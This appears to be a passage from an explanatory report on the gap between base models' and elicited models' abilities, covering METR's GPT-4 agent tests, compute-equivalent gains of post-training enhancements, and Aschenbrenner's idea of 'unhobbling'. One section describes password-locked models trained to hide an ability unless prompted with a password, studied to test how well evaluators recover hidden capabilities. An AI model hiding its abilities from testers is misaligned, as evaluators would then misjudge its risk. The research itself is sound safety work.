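The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, simple web services to build, two beginner's hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment. METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which gave small families more weight. Even so, four families of question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 61% of the total. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

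With the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points), and the June 2023 version completed 30% (±6). OpenAI's post-training had therefore added about 25 points (METR gives 26, presumably from unrounded figures). This was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most advanced scaffold.

METR's own improvements added less. With all the tools and the reward model, the June version completed 38%, give or take 6 points. The further gain of 8 points was not statistically significant.

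METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they evaluate it. A test of the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. METR concluded more tentatively that it isn't easy to raise a model's ability dramatically after competent fine-tuning for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger. The evidence for the second is weaker because a result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the true gain was small. If the two margins of error were independent, the gain from METR's work could be anywhere between zero and about 16 points, though they are not quite independent because both agents attempted the same tasks. The result also depends on how skilled METR's staff were at elicitation and how long they spent on it. Two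 publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so more complicated software doesn't always help.

METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it thought would be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at one or more of their tasks. Choosing tasks this way tends to spread the agents' scores apart. METR also spent only a day or two on a prompt for the base model. A better prompt might have raised the base model's 5% and narrowed the measured gap, although writing it would also have been elicitation.

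Other features of the study could have made the estimates too low. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on fairly similar tasks, so there might be more room for easy improvement on dangerous tasks, which are further from the company's aims. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, without direct access to the weights, and had not tried obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had also put less effort into its GPT-3.5 agents. If that hurt their performance, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was smaller than it looked, and the effect of post-training was larger by comparison.

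Before GPT-4's release, a team led by Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, forecast how quickly the public would get the model to do things the testers had thought impossible. Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* in July 2024 that the public had found fewer than the team expected. She said GPT-4 had improved through OpenAI's continued post-training, and nobody had found a single trick that greatly improved it. But she also said there was no good evidence of upper bounds on what a model could do. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, it apparently could not fix all the spurious failures in its ten days of access. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and METR could not confidently set an upper limit.

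Later accounts have sometimes overstated the study's findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, credits METR with showing that differences due to elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions. In METR's figures for GPT-4, post-training had about the same effect as one step between model generations, and METR's own scaffolding had a smaller effect.

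### Converting improvements into training compute

METR measured a sequence of changes to one model. Three months earlier, a group from Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation), Epoch AI and other institutions had compared many separate techniques on different models. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), called these techniques post-training enhancements, meaning changes made after a model's initial training that improve it at little cost compared with retraining it. The name is slightly misleading because some of the techniques involve no training.

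"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" sorts post-training enhancements into five types. Tool use includes teaching a model to work with a calculator or a web browser. Prompting changes the text the model receives, and scaffolding organises the model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. Solution selection picks one answer from many that the model produces. Data generation produces more or better examples for fine-tuning.

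Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, and a 5-point gain on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than a 5-point gain on a general knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this amount the compute-equivalent gain.

To calculate an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. The definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as possible for their compute.

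Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and looked for comparisons in published results. Often they could find only a lower bound. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each word problem and submitted the one that a second model, a verifier, rated highest. It solved more problems than a version with 175 billion parameters and no verifier, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The verifier was therefore worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

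Where they had scores for several sizes of model, they could estimate a single value by assuming that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Here is an invented example. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points to a score and an enhancement adds 7. The enhancement is worth seven-tenths of an order of magnitude, so the gain is 10^0.7, or about 5 times. In general, if tenfold compute adds s points and the enhancement adds e, then

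compute-equivalent gain = 10^(e/s).

The result depends heavily on s. If tenfold compute added only 5 points in the same example, the 7-point enhancement would be worth 10^1.4, or about 25 times. If it added 1 point, the gain would be 10 million times, although the enhancement would still add only 7 points. A huge compute-equivalent gain can mean that the enhancement is very good, or only that extra training barely improves scores on that test.

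The table gives some of the main estimates by Davidson and colleagues. The one-time cost is the compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is the compute for each answer, compared with what the same model uses without the enhancement.

| Type | Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
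| Prompting | A few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
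| Data generation | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier tests; over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Data generation | InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. A summary by Epoch AI gives the typical range as 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, but these figures leave out human labour, which can be considerable. People had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for one improved verifier.

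The compute-equivalent gain leaves out running costs. On the programming test, LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, which had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, but it multiplied the cost of every answer by about 80. If a developer instead uses ten times the training compute and divides the increase equally between parameters and data, the model has about three times the parameters, and each token costs only about three times as much to generate. For a company with millions of users, training the larger model could be the cheaper way to get the same score. For someone who needs only a few answers, perhaps for a harmful purpose, the enhancement would be far cheaper.

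### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent a technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. Some comparisons involved models that differed in more than compute, and developers often had not trained the models as efficiently as they could have.

The estimate of 9 for chain-of-thought comes from Google's PaLM models, where prompting the 62-billion-parameter version to write out its steps helped more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version. But Google had trained the larger version on too little data for its size. With better training it would have scored higher, and the estimate would have been lower. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. The eighth gave 0.05, which they dismissed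 as meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, where chain-of-thought helps most, so PaLM's poor training explains only part of the difference.

The largest estimates look the least reliable. InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900 is based on which answers people preferred, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that people prefer. The formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a hard mathematics test for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with taking the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the formula's figures implausible and suspected that scores don't rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. They list a lower bound of 2,000 for the combination on hard mathematics.

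A gain measured on one size of model may not hold for another. Larger models often benefit more from chain-of-thought and tools, so an experiment on a small model can understate how much an enhancement will help the next generation. The measure also doesn't work for tasks the unimproved model can't do at all. For example, no base model can synthesise a chemical by itself, so no amount of training compute would match connecting one to laboratory equipment.

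Davidson and colleagues also expected the gains from several enhancements to overlap. If two techniques each give a tenfold gain, using both should usually give less than a hundredfold gain, because they may fix the same mistakes. They had too little data to say how much less. The results of adding techniques can also be irregular, as they were for DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode. A version with about 1 billion parameters solved 6.7% of problems at first and 12.2% after its developers had added six techniques one after another. Three of the six additions lowered the score slightly, and one raised it by almost 4 points.

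Despite these faults, the study supports a practical conclusion that doesn't depend on exact figures. Cheap changes can improve a model as much as a far more expensive training run, and many more people can afford them. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test models with the best available enhancements and still treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommended a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level its developer considers dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy already had such a buffer. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and reached the threshold once it had passed half of the tasks.

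The right size for a buffer depends on how fast enhancements improve. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, outsiders can keep adding enhancements for years, and any risk assessment should take this into account. A project for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, soon tried to extend the study into a forecast of how compute-equivalent gains grow over time. Its estimates were very rough, and its main finding was that the data were insufficient. The project called for experiments on how well enhancements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities in place of averages over ordinary benchmarks.

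The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since suggested that elicitation experiments could forecast later models' abilities with few resources. The suggestion fits Clark's account of how Anthropic came to develop Mythos.

### How little training is enough?

METR's study and the compute-equivalent gain both measure how much performance improves. Neither shows whether the improvement came from drawing out an ability the model already had or from adding a new one. OpenAI's post-training could have raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% in either way.

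Researchers can study elicitation by itself by hiding a model's ability on purpose. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered almost all of it, and in some cases 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. Demonstrations from a weaker model helped less, raising the locked model above the weaker model's level but not to its own full ability. This matters for safety tests because testers may have no expert demonstrations and may have to use an older model's work instead. *The Elicitation Game* compared several elicitation techniques on models of this kind and found fine-tuning the most reliable.

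In these experiments, the researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it. With an ordinary base model, one clue is how much new information training adds. If a tiny adjustment produces a large improvement, most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, measured how much of the gap between a base model's performance and its performance after full fine-tuning could be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training between thousands and tens of thousands closed 95%. The results followed an S-shaped logistic curve across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

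These are tiny changes to models that typically have billions of parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits of storage, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of plain text. That could hold something like an instruction to use the mathematics the model has already learned, but it is too little for a course in mathematics.

The "up to 50%" figure applies only to the most favourable cases. The study also treats full fine-tuning as the limit of what the model can reach, whereas METR's evaluators worry about abilities that fine-tuning on their own data might miss. Part of the recovered difference might also come from the form of the answers. A base model that can work out the right answer but rambles without stating it will fail an automatic test, and a small adjustment may be enough to correct this.

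Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a measure of the information that a model takes in from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. They add these losses together and subtract what the fully trained model would lose on the same number of new examples. The result is the excess description length:

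EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new ones.

In another invented example, two models each start with a loss of 2 bits per question, the same as guessing among four options, and finish at 0.2 bits after 1,000 training examples. The first drops to 0.2 after 10 examples, so its EDL is 10 × (2 − 0.2) = 18 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits. Ordinary tests before and after training would give identical results for both models, but the difference in EDL suggests that the first already had the ability and the second had to learn it.

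*Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML study, tested the measure on several model families and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to draw it out. Controlled experiments showed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

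This measure comes closest so far to the test that OpenAI's 2021 definition of latent ability lacked. It replaces that definition's "much smaller quantity of data" with a number of bits, which researchers can count. It works best at the extremes, where post-training almost entirely draws out a skill or almost entirely teaches it. Much post-training probably does some of each, and the total number of bits doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement came from each. The measure is also of little use for scaffolding, which improves a system without changing any weights.

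### Percentage points and multiples of compute

The two main ways of measuring the gap measure different things. METR kept the base model and the set of 195 tasks the same and counted how many more tasks the model completed as people improved its scaffolding and trained it further. Its results are in percentage points and apply only to those tasks. Davidson and colleagues took one enhancement, or sometimes a combination, and estimated how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect on a particular benchmark. Their results are ratios of training compute.

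Percentage points add and ratios multiply, so "25 points plus a factor of 5" is meaningless. Converting one into the other requires knowing how scores on METR's tasks rise with training compute. The only clue is that OpenAI's post-training helped GPT-4 about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which would make the post-training worth roughly a factor of 10. But OpenAI hadn't published the training compute of either model, the models may differ in more than compute, and METR suspected that it had overestimated the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

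Even after a good conversion, the results would not be safe to combine, because they partly measure the same things. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 included the kind of instruction training used to make InstructGPT. METR's best agent used extra tools and chose the best of eight actions, which Davidson and colleagues would count as tool use and solution selection. Multiplying Davidson and colleagues' estimates for these techniques by METR's converted result would count the same improvements twice.

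The two scales also differ when scores are close to the maximum. Once a model completes 98% of a set of tasks, no enhancement can add more than 2 percentage points. The compute-equivalent gain on the same tasks could still be in the thousands, because extra training compute would also raise the score very little.

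## What did the 2024 essay mean by the word?

Aschenbrenner defined unhobbling three times in one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, each time differently, and some changes to a model count as unhobbling under one definition but not another. In one paragraph of that chapter, he cited as evidence of unhobbling both METR's results, which were in percentage points, and Davidson and colleagues' results, which were in multiples of compute.

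### Three definitions

In his introduction, Aschenbrenner describes unhobbling as "fixing obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default". He says this means unlocking latent abilities and giving models tools, and that it leads to "step-changes in usefulness". This is the only definition that mentions tools, and it lists them separately from latent abilities. The separation makes sense because a model with a web browser can report this morning's news, which can't have been latent in weights that finished training months ago. But the definition covers only obvious faults, so it seems to exclude improvements that nobody foresaw.

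He defines the word again when he discusses algorithms. "Within-paradigm" algorithmic improvements produce a better base model from the same compute, and he counts them as multipliers of compute. Unhobbling is "paradigm-expanding/application-expanding" progress, which unlocks what base models can do. Under this definition, the improvement need not be obvious or cheap. A new and very expensive kind of training would qualify if it let people use models for something new. But it must be algorithmic progress, and it is a stretch to describe connecting a model to a company's email that way.

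The remaining definition, which introduces his list of past examples, covers algorithmic improvements "beyond just training better base models" that unleash a model's capabilities, often for a fraction of the compute used in pre-training. It is the broadest of the definitions because it mainly just excludes training better base models. A round of post-training that makes a chatbot slightly better at mathematics would count, even though it opens up no new application and is hardly a step-change. This is also the only definition that mentions how much compute an improvement takes, and the word "often" means that one requiring a lot of compute can still qualify.

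All three definitions assume that the model already has some ability that people aren't using. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner attributes this ability to the rich internal representations of the world that a base model has to build to predict text well. By default, the model uses these representations only to predict more text. The "hobble" is therefore the training task, and nobody intended it as a restriction. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, early reader Zvi Mowshowitz was "torn" about the word because it implies that something had hobbled the system.

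Aschenbrenner doesn't always limit "unhobbling" to releasing abilities a model already has. He thought the models of 2024 could not work on a project for weeks because they went off course or got stuck. He wrote that they had most of the raw capabilities but still needed to "learn a few extra skills on top", such as making plans and correcting their own errors. In a footnote he concedes that this will take a new kind of training, because hardly anyone has published a complete record of their thoughts over a month of work. He still calls this unhobbling, so his use of the word includes teaching a model a modest amount, as long as most of what it needs came from pre-training, though he never says how much teaching would be too much.

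The boundary between unhobbling and better algorithms is also blurred in places. Aschenbrenner expected developers to run short of internet text, and in his section on algorithmic efficiency he discusses reinforcement learning and self-play as ways for a model to learn more from limited data. A few pages later, he treats reinforcement learning as a form of unhobbling. He told Patel that the two problems were "very related", which is reasonable, but anyone measuring the three sources of progress separately would have to decide where to count reinforcement learning.

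### The part of the forecast without a number

Aschenbrenner's method is to "count the OOMs", and his count from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came to between 4.5 and 6 for compute and algorithms together. He then made a similar count for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, nearly 3 plausible |
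| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Compute and algorithms together | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

A gain of 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000. His trend lines, at half an OOM a year from each of the two sources, give 4 OOMs over the "four years" he usually mentions. Most of the difference arises because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027. His separate estimates reach 5 only if compute grows by about 3 OOMs, the top of his range. He thought that much growth would take a computing cluster costing over $100 billion.

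He compares models with schoolchildren to show what 5 OOMs would achieve, though he calls the comparison "highly imperfect." GPT-2 was like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a PhD.

The bottom row of the table has no numbers because Aschenbrenner gives no annual rate for unhobbling, though he mentions it in the same sentence as the two trend lines in his summary at the top of the chapter. His main graph shows only base models, according to its caption. The PDF edition of the essay also has a chart that puts unhobbling beside compute and algorithms, but it is labelled "rough illustration". He instead describes unhobbling as a change in kind. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it turned a program that continued text into one that answered questions. He expected that by 2027 it would turn the chatbot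 into an agent that could join a company like a newly hired remote worker, read its documents, and spend weeks on a project alone.

Aschenbrenner couldn't have forecast unhobbling just by extending a trend line. Compute can keep growing for as long as someone pays for it, but he accepts in an addendum that unhobblings "are likely finite". For example, once a model can use a computer, that improvement can't be made again.

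Aschenbrenner guessed that the gains from unhobbling so far were at least roughly comparable to those from compute and from algorithmic efficiency. He added that if unhobbling counts as algorithmic progress, algorithms might account for most of the total gains.

His most explicit conversion comes from board games. In 2021 Andy Jones had trained programs of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. A smaller program could match a larger one if it had longer to think. About 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. Aschenbrenner imagined a language model that could use 4 OOMs more computation on a problem, enough to go from a few minutes of human-equivalent thought to several months. At Jones's rate of exchange this would be worth

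4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs

of training compute. He wrote "3" in the essay and told Patel 3.5, attributing the result to a paper on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The difference is small. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate applies at all, as Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Aschenbrenner himself wrote only that this would follow "if a similar relationship held".

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends heavily on unhobbling, though he doesn't put a number on it. By AGI he means a system that could fully do his own job or that of an AI researcher, and a program that only answers questions can't do either, however clever its answers. He lists among the ways he might be wrong the possibility that unhobbling doesn't go far enough and the world is "stuck with merely expert chatbots". Readers can check his trends in compute and algorithms against a decade of data, but the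 step from chatbot to coworker has only one precedent, the step from base model to chatbot.

He also thought this last step might not need a much better base model than GPT-4. If so, a remote worker could be built without a good part of the 5 OOMs, and when it arrived would depend mostly on unhobbling, for which he had no trend.

Unhobbling has another role in the next chapter, where he argues that AI systems able to do AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He considers limited compute for experiments the most important obstacle. But researchers can look for unhobblings without a big pre-training run, so automated researchers could start there. He suggests they might find a way of doing reinforcement learning that is worth "a couple OOMs" and use those gains to go faster. He also expects that the first systems capable of some AI research may need a year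 or two more work, including "some final unhobbling", before they can do all of it.

In 2024, a business that wanted to use GPT-4 had to reorganise its work around the model, a tedious job that Aschenbrenner calls "schlep". Businesses would have to do much less of this for an agent that reads email, attends video calls and takes instructions like an employee. He therefore thought that such agents might arrive before most companies had finished adapting to chatbots, and that the economic value of AI would then jump, which he compared to a sonic boom. In the interview he said he was "so bearish" on start-ups that sell thin products built around existing models, because they were betting that progress would stall.

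The web edition makes some of these claims more strongly than the PDF. On the website, unhobbling "is what actually enabled these models to become useful", and Aschenbrenner expects the sonic boom. In the PDF, unhobbling is "a huge part of" what made them useful, and the boom "might" happen. The PDF's wording is easier to defend, because the same post-training applied to GPT-2, which could barely count to five, would not have produced ChatGPT.

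### The borrowed figures

Aschenbrenner cites two general studies for the size of unhobbling gains. He writes that Epoch AI's survey, by Davidson and colleagues, found typical gains in effective compute of 5 to 30 times "on many benchmarks". The range comes from Epoch AI's web summary of the survey, where Davidson and colleagues give it for "relevant" benchmarks, meaning those that test something the enhancement helps with. (The line under the summary's title has 5 to 20.) A calculator, for example, helps on benchmarks that involve arithmetic but not on translation. Davidson and colleagues warn in the full paper that an enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything.

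A gain of 5 to 30 times is 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gain from one such technique is therefore comparable to the 1 to 2 OOMs that Aschenbrenner credits to better algorithms between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but well short of the 3.5 to 4 OOMs he credits to compute. Matching the gain from compute would require combining several techniques, and Davidson and colleagues were unsure how much improvement the techniques could provide together.

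The range of 5 to 30 also leaves out the first technique on Aschenbrenner's list, training on human preferences, which turned base models into chatbots. The estimates for InstructGPT, which was trained this way, ran from no gain to more than 3,900 times depending on the test. Many of the other estimates were only lower bounds, so the true gains on those benchmarks may be higher. On the whole, Aschenbrenner reported the survey's headline correctly but made it sound more general than it was.

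His account of METR's study needs a closer look. He writes that performance on METR's agent tasks rose from 5% with the base model to 20% with GPT-4 "as posttrained on release", and then to nearly 40% through better post-training, tools and scaffolding. METR's own results look like this:

| Model and scaffold | METR's text | Aschenbrenner's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) | 5% |
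| GPT-4 as released in March 2023, basic scaffold | No figure | 20% |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) | Not mentioned |
| The June 2023 version with all tools and a reward model | 38% (±6) | "Nearly 40%" |

METR tested the March version and plotted its score on a chart but did not give the number in the text, so Aschenbrenner probably read the 20% off the chart. His other two figures are accurate, although he describes the 38% as GPT-4's performance "today", when METR had tested a version of the model that was a year old by the time he published.

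The essay omits the result for the June version with the basic scaffold, which is the only one that separates OpenAI's later post-training from METR's work on tools and scaffolding. If the March version scored about 20%, OpenAI's further post-training added about 10 points in three months, and METR's work added another 8, which was not statistically significant. Over the whole sequence the score rose by 33 points, of which post-training accounts for 25, or about three-quarters. The essay attributes a jump from 20% to nearly 40% to three causes without showing how much each contributed.

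METR's study tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to get after competent fine-tuning. Aschenbrenner cited the same study but wrote that developers were "rapidly picking low-hanging fruit". The two views are compatible if the remaining easy gains are in training, where METR's access was limited. But the study gives little support to the claim that better scaffolding around a finished model would produce the agent he predicted. METR also described the study as a basis for "very approximate estimates" of what further elicitation would achieve.

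### Two paths to agents

In his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner explained more clearly than in the essay how he expected a chatbot to become an agent. He said there were "two paths to agents".

He credited one of them to Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who had been on the podcast earlier in 2024 and had argued that larger models would bring "more nines of reliability". Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. A year later, Patel reminded Douglas of his view that missing nines were what was holding agents back.

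Adding a single nine to a model's reliability can make a large difference on long projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the project in 0.99^100, or about 37%, of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%. On this path, long projects start to work once bigger models make few enough mistakes, without anyone having to invent anything specifically for agents.

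On the other path, the model learns to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Aschenbrenner borrowed psychologists' distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In his example, a driver is on autopilot most of the time but asks the passenger to stop talking while working out what to do at a confusing construction zone. He called improving the autopilot through scaling the "brute force" way to get agents, whereas unhobbling would add the ability to stop and think.

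In the example above, a model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes leaves only 0.1% of steps uncorrected. It finishes the project about 90% of the time, like the model with an extra nine. Checking and repairing take more computation, but they don't require a better autopilot.

Aschenbrenner thought this might be fairly easy to teach because the model would have to learn only a few kinds of token. It would use one kind to mark a mistake and a decision to think again, and another to set out a plan or criticise a draft. If it used these well, it could keep thinking coherently for millions of tokens instead of a few hundred.

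Patel wasn't convinced it would be easy. He pointed out that few animals have anything like System 2 and that evolution took a long time to produce it in people. Pre-training had trillions of tokens of text to learn from, and he asked what the equivalent would be here. Aschenbrenner answered that pre-training had already done the hardest part, because a model that predicts text well has learned a lot about how the world works. In robotics, he said, developers have no comparable data and must start from scratch with reinforcement learning. He also compared models to students. Young children need a teacher, but by college a smart student can learn alone from a textbook by trying problems, failing and trying again. He thought models were just reaching this stage.

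The reply gives a reason to expect that teaching System 2 to a pre-trained model would be easier than evolving it from scratch. It doesn't show that the teaching would be easy, and Aschenbrenner didn't claim to know whether it would be. He said it would take a while to figure out. When Patel joked that a while for him meant half a year, Aschenbrenner answered, "I don't know, between six months and three years."

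That means between December 2024 and June 2027, counting from the interview's release in June 2024. The latest date is still before his deadline for AGI, but it leaves only about six months to turn the discovery into a remote worker. Later in the conversation, he predicted that both paths would contribute, with scaling making models more reliable and unhobbling making them more like agents. Faster progress on one path could therefore offset slower progress on the other, which makes his forecast less fragile than it would be with unhobbling alone.

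### What he cites and what he doesn't

The term seems to be Aschenbrenner's own. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* credits him with coining it in June 2024. The idea had more than one source, and he names some of them. Besides the two studies, he cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said on Patel's podcast in May that later versions of GPT-4 owed their improvement to post-training. The PDF's link for METR leads to a page called "elicitation-gap", so Aschenbrenner had evidently come across the evaluators' term, although he doesn't use it in the chapter.

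Aschenbrenner uses the word "overhang" several times but cites no earlier writing about overhangs. He describes "a large overhang of compute" when OpenAI went from GPT-2, a fairly small experiment, to filling a whole data centre for GPT-3. He also writes of a "test-time compute overhang" and once, in quotation marks, an "agency-overhang". He cites Andy Jones's experiments on Hex but doesn't mention that Jones asked in 2020 whether AI was in an overhang. He also quotes Gwern Branwen joking, in private correspondence, about a depressed neural network with a galaxy-sized brain that has to predict misspelled answers on benchmarks. The joke is very close in spirit to Branwen's 2020 complaint that bad prompts had sabotaged GPT-3, which Aschenbrenner doesn't mention.

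The idea of unhobbling probably descends from the older writing on overhangs, but the chapter doesn't document a connection. Clark's phrase "capability overhang" was easy to come across in 2023, when Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. That March, for example, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Clark's passage about GPT-4 on his widely read blog (Willison (2023)).

"Agency overhang" also predates the essay. *The Agency Overhang*, a LessWrong post from spring 2023, uses it for the gap between what GPT-4 could do quickly and its poor ability to carry out multi-step plans. The post attributes "lots of latent planning ability" to language models and describes how scaffolding such as AutoGPT might draw it out. Aschenbrenner's account of how a chatbot becomes an agent is nearly the same. He may have read the post, heard the phrase in conversation, or come up with it independently.

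Conversation probably mattered a good deal. In May, Patel had asked Schulman whether each step from five-minute tasks to hour-long and week-long ones would need ten times as much compute, or whether there was a more direct way. That is close to the choice between the two paths. In the June interview, Patel said that part of a question he had put to Schulman came from dinners with Aschenbrenner, Douglas and a couple of others. Ideas worked out over dinner don't leave citations, so it would be unfair to read too much into the lack of them.

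The three-part division is probably also related to an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Scale, schlep, and systems*. That essay attributes the surprising progress of language models largely to scale and partly to schlep, the laborious work of making something usable out of a model. Its "scale" includes both more compute and more efficient use of compute, which Aschenbrenner counts separately. His "unhobbling" covers much of the rest. He kept the word "schlep" but used it for the work left to customers.

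### From a safety margin to a forecast

Before 2024, most of the people who tried to measure hidden ability were worried about it. In METR's example protocol, the margin that testers add to a model's score can allow for a larger training run as well as some months of further elicitation. Aschenbrenner's forecast combines much the same factors, as base models grow and people also get more out of them. METR hoped to find scaling laws that would let testers predict how a score would rise with effective compute and with elicitation effort. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, the SaferAI project's attempt at such a prediction, was also meant to help with risk assessment.

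METR treated the rise from 5% to 38% as a reason to be careful with a model that scores 5%, while Aschenbrenner read it as a sign of how useful models were about to become. He differs even more from *The Agency Overhang*, which describes almost the same gap, warns that somebody might close it quickly, and recommends that developers stop training more powerful models until they understand agents much better. Aschenbrenner built closing the gap into his timetable for AGI. He was worried about AGI too, and much of the rest of *Situational Awareness* deals with its dangers, but this chapter treats hidden ability mainly as a source of progress.

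Davidson and colleagues saw it that way before Aschenbrenner did. They open their paper by saying that it's important to understand what drives AI progress, and complain that forecasters had paid little attention to anything after pre-training. They predicted that cheap enhancements would keep improving models, but did not forecast their combined effect. Aschenbrenner gave the enhancements one name, ranked them alongside compute and algorithms, and said what they would produce by 2027.

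The new purpose requires more precise evidence. Someone setting a safety margin can round up a rough estimate, because overestimating leads only to some unnecessary caution, but rounding up would bias a prediction of a date. METR and Davidson and colleagues had offered their figures as rough guides to how much capability a test might miss. The figures are good enough to show that the gap between a base model and a well-developed product was large in 2023, but they are little help in predicting how fast the next gap would close.

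## Which interventions had already been made by 2024?

Aschenbrenner listed six changes that he thought had already unhobbled language models by June 2024: training on human preferences, chain-of-thought prompting, scaffolding, tools, longer contexts and further post-training of GPT-4. He gave most of them only a line or two and a couple of figures. The evidence behind those figures comes from very different kinds of tests and supports some of his claims much better than others.

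### Training on human preferences

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they did it. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they picked with a screening test, and trained the model in three steps:

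1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from its customers.
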